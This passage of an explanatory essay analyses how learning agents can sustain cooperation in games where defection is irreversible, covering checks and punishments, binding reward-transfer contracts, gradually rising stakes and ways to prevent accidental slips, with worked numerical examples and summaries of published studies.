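|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.80 | 86% |
| 2 | 3.42 | 76% |
| 5 | 7.37 | 60% |
| 10 | 11.72 | 48% |
| For ever | 18.00 | 38% |

Blocking defections without punishing them is not enough unless the check is perfect, because a player loses nothing by trying. A fine of 12 for each blocked attempt would deter defection about as well as ten rounds of punishment, without also hurting the partner.

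Estimates of p are likely to be too high if they come from tests with accidental or clumsy defections, since a deliberate defector will look for attempts that the check misses. The punishment is safe only because two players who defect together stay in the good state. If one of them miscounts and returns to cooperation a round early, the other becomes a lone defector, and the check may fail to stop the move to the refuge.

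### Binding contracts between learning agents

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds a contract to a Markov game before play begins. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward between agents based on the state and their actions, along with a payment on signing. The rule takes effect only if every agent accepts it. The agents may still choose any action, but the contract then transfers rewards as agreed.

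In their example, two players get −1 each if they cooperate and −2 each if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim gets −3. Under a contract that makes a defector pay the other player 1.5, a lone defector and its victim both get −1.5. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, with a wide enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one that is stable from every state) maximises the agents' total reward. The theorem covers all Markov games with full information, including those where players cannot undo a defection. It requires contracts to allow large transfers, up to the largest possible reward in a round divided by 1 − δ. In the safe refuge, that limit is 5/0.1 = 50, well above the 11 needed.

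Enforcing the contract requires knowing who defected. In the refuge, the state is enough to tell, because the defector is the player earning 4. In mutual ruin, the state is the same whoever caused it, so enforcement would have to rely on observing the players' actions.

The proof also shows that the gain from a contract goes to the proposer. Without a contract, two selfish players in the refuge game defect for ever and get 10 each. One player could propose that a lone defector pays 12 and that the partner pays 20 for signing. Cooperation then gives the proposer 50 and the partner 10, the same as the partner would get without the contract. Letting several agents make proposals does not solve this, because the equilibria may then no longer maximise the total reward. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the transfers instead, which may also lower the total.

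Their experiments used five games with 2, 4 and 8 agents, and five training runs of each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best joint outcome at every group size. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, standard training with contracts worked less well for 4 and 8 agents. The researchers therefore developed a two-stage method in which agents first play under randomly chosen contracts to learn what each is worth, then learn which to propose and accept.

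In the three more complex games, this method nearly always did at least as well as training a single controller for all agents. The exception was Harvest with two agents, who had enough space to stay out of each other's way. The Harvest contract is close to what a commons with a trap would need. An agent that takes an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby pays the other agents up to 10, although the apple is worth only 1.

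None of these experiments tests enforcement, because the program changes the rewards automatically and agents cannot break a contract. The agents also sign before they can act. If they negotiated in the good state of the refuge game instead, one could defect before the contract was signed.

Two studies let language models write the agreements. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a bargaining benchmark with contracts ranging from formal rules to ordinary language. It reports that agents perform poorly when their positions are unequal, which is a concern for traps like the refuge, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *CoopEval* (2026) asks agents to propose contracts, or mediators that act for them. It also cites an earlier result that unilateral promises of payment do not secure cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Contracts that need everyone's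 acceptance avoid this problem.

### Raising the stakes gradually

Players without an enforcer might begin with low stakes and raise them as cooperation continues. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) analyses a game in which each player can raise its level of cooperation but never lower it. One example is disarmament, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed. In this game cooperation is irreversible, rather than defection, but the players face a similar difficulty because they can punish a partner only by refusing to give more, not by withdrawing what they have already given.

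In one example, a player's payoff each round is the partner's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own, and δ is 0.8. Full cooperation would mean a level of 1. In the best symmetric equilibrium the players start at 0.4, and their condition for stability simplifies to

next level = 0.4 + (current level)² / 1.6

The level rises to 0.5, 0.56 and 0.59, reaches only 0.69 in the tenth round, and approaches 0.8 but never reaches it. The increases can never stop, because a player would have no reason to make its last increase if it expected none from its partner afterwards. The eventual loss is small, since each player earns 0.48 a round at a level of 0.8, compared with 0.50 under full cooperation.

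In the safe refuge, suppose all payoffs are multiplied by a stake that grows each round, and that a defector's refuge income stays at the stake it had when it defected. Waiting is then worthwhile if cooperating for ever at rising stakes is worth more than defecting now:

3 / (1 − 0.9g) > 41

where g is the growth factor. The stake has to rise by about 3% in every round, and in a hundred rounds it becomes 19 times as large. When the growth stops, the players again gain 11 times the stake by defecting. If they know in advance when that will be, the problem spreads backwards. A player who expects mutual defection next round will defect now unless the stake is about to more than quadruple.

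Chisik (2001) models trade agreements with a form of gradual cooperation that avoids this weakness. Countries that trade with each other make investments that are useful only in that relationship, so over time they would lose more by leaving it. If each round of cooperation in the refuge game lowered the refuge payoff by 0.1, defection would stop being profitable after 13 rounds. A deposit that started above 11 and shrank by 0.9 a round could deter defection until then.

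There appears to be no published test of gradual stakes with learning agents in a game where defection is irreversible.

### Preventing slips

Deposits, levies and contracts work by changing what a player wants to do, so they can prevent slips only if the player can avoid them by taking more care. A deposit can still compensate the victim. After a slip in the refuge game, a deposit of 12 leaves the victim with 12 and the player who slipped with 29. Full compensation would require a deposit of 30.

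In mutual ruin, only slips need to be prevented, because a player who defects deliberately already loses 25. If one of the two players slips in 1% of rounds, as in the earlier comparison, a check that blocks 90% of these slips without punishing anyone raises the value of the game to each player from 27.5 to about 29.7. Asking players to confirm their actions might achieve this, but it would not stop a deliberate defector in the refuge.

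Punishing blocked attempts deters deliberate defection but makes slips more harmful. In the refuge game, permanent punishment after a blocked slip leaves each player with 12, or 24 together. If the check had let the slip through, their total would have been 41, all of it going to the player who slipped. With two rounds of punishment, they get about 53. Permanent punishment deters defection even when the check catches only 38% of attempts, but a better check with a shorter punishment is preferable where slips are likely.

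False alarms also favor two-round punishments over permanent ones. If the check wrongly flags someone in 1% of rounds and there are no other errors, the game is worth 29.7 to each player with two-round punishments and 28.3 with permanent ones.

Designers can sometimes protect against both deliberate and accidental defection by making the irreversible action happen only if both players choose it. A lone defector then cannot reach the refuge, and its partner has no reason to agree. If each player slips independently in 1% of rounds, both slip together in only 0.01%. Over a hundred rounds, the chance of an accidental move to the trap falls from about 87% to 1%. But two copies of the same program may make the same mistake at the same moment, and if their slips always coincide, the chance is still 63%. Designers also cannot impose this rule on actions such as overfishing, where one player's catch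 can do the damage.
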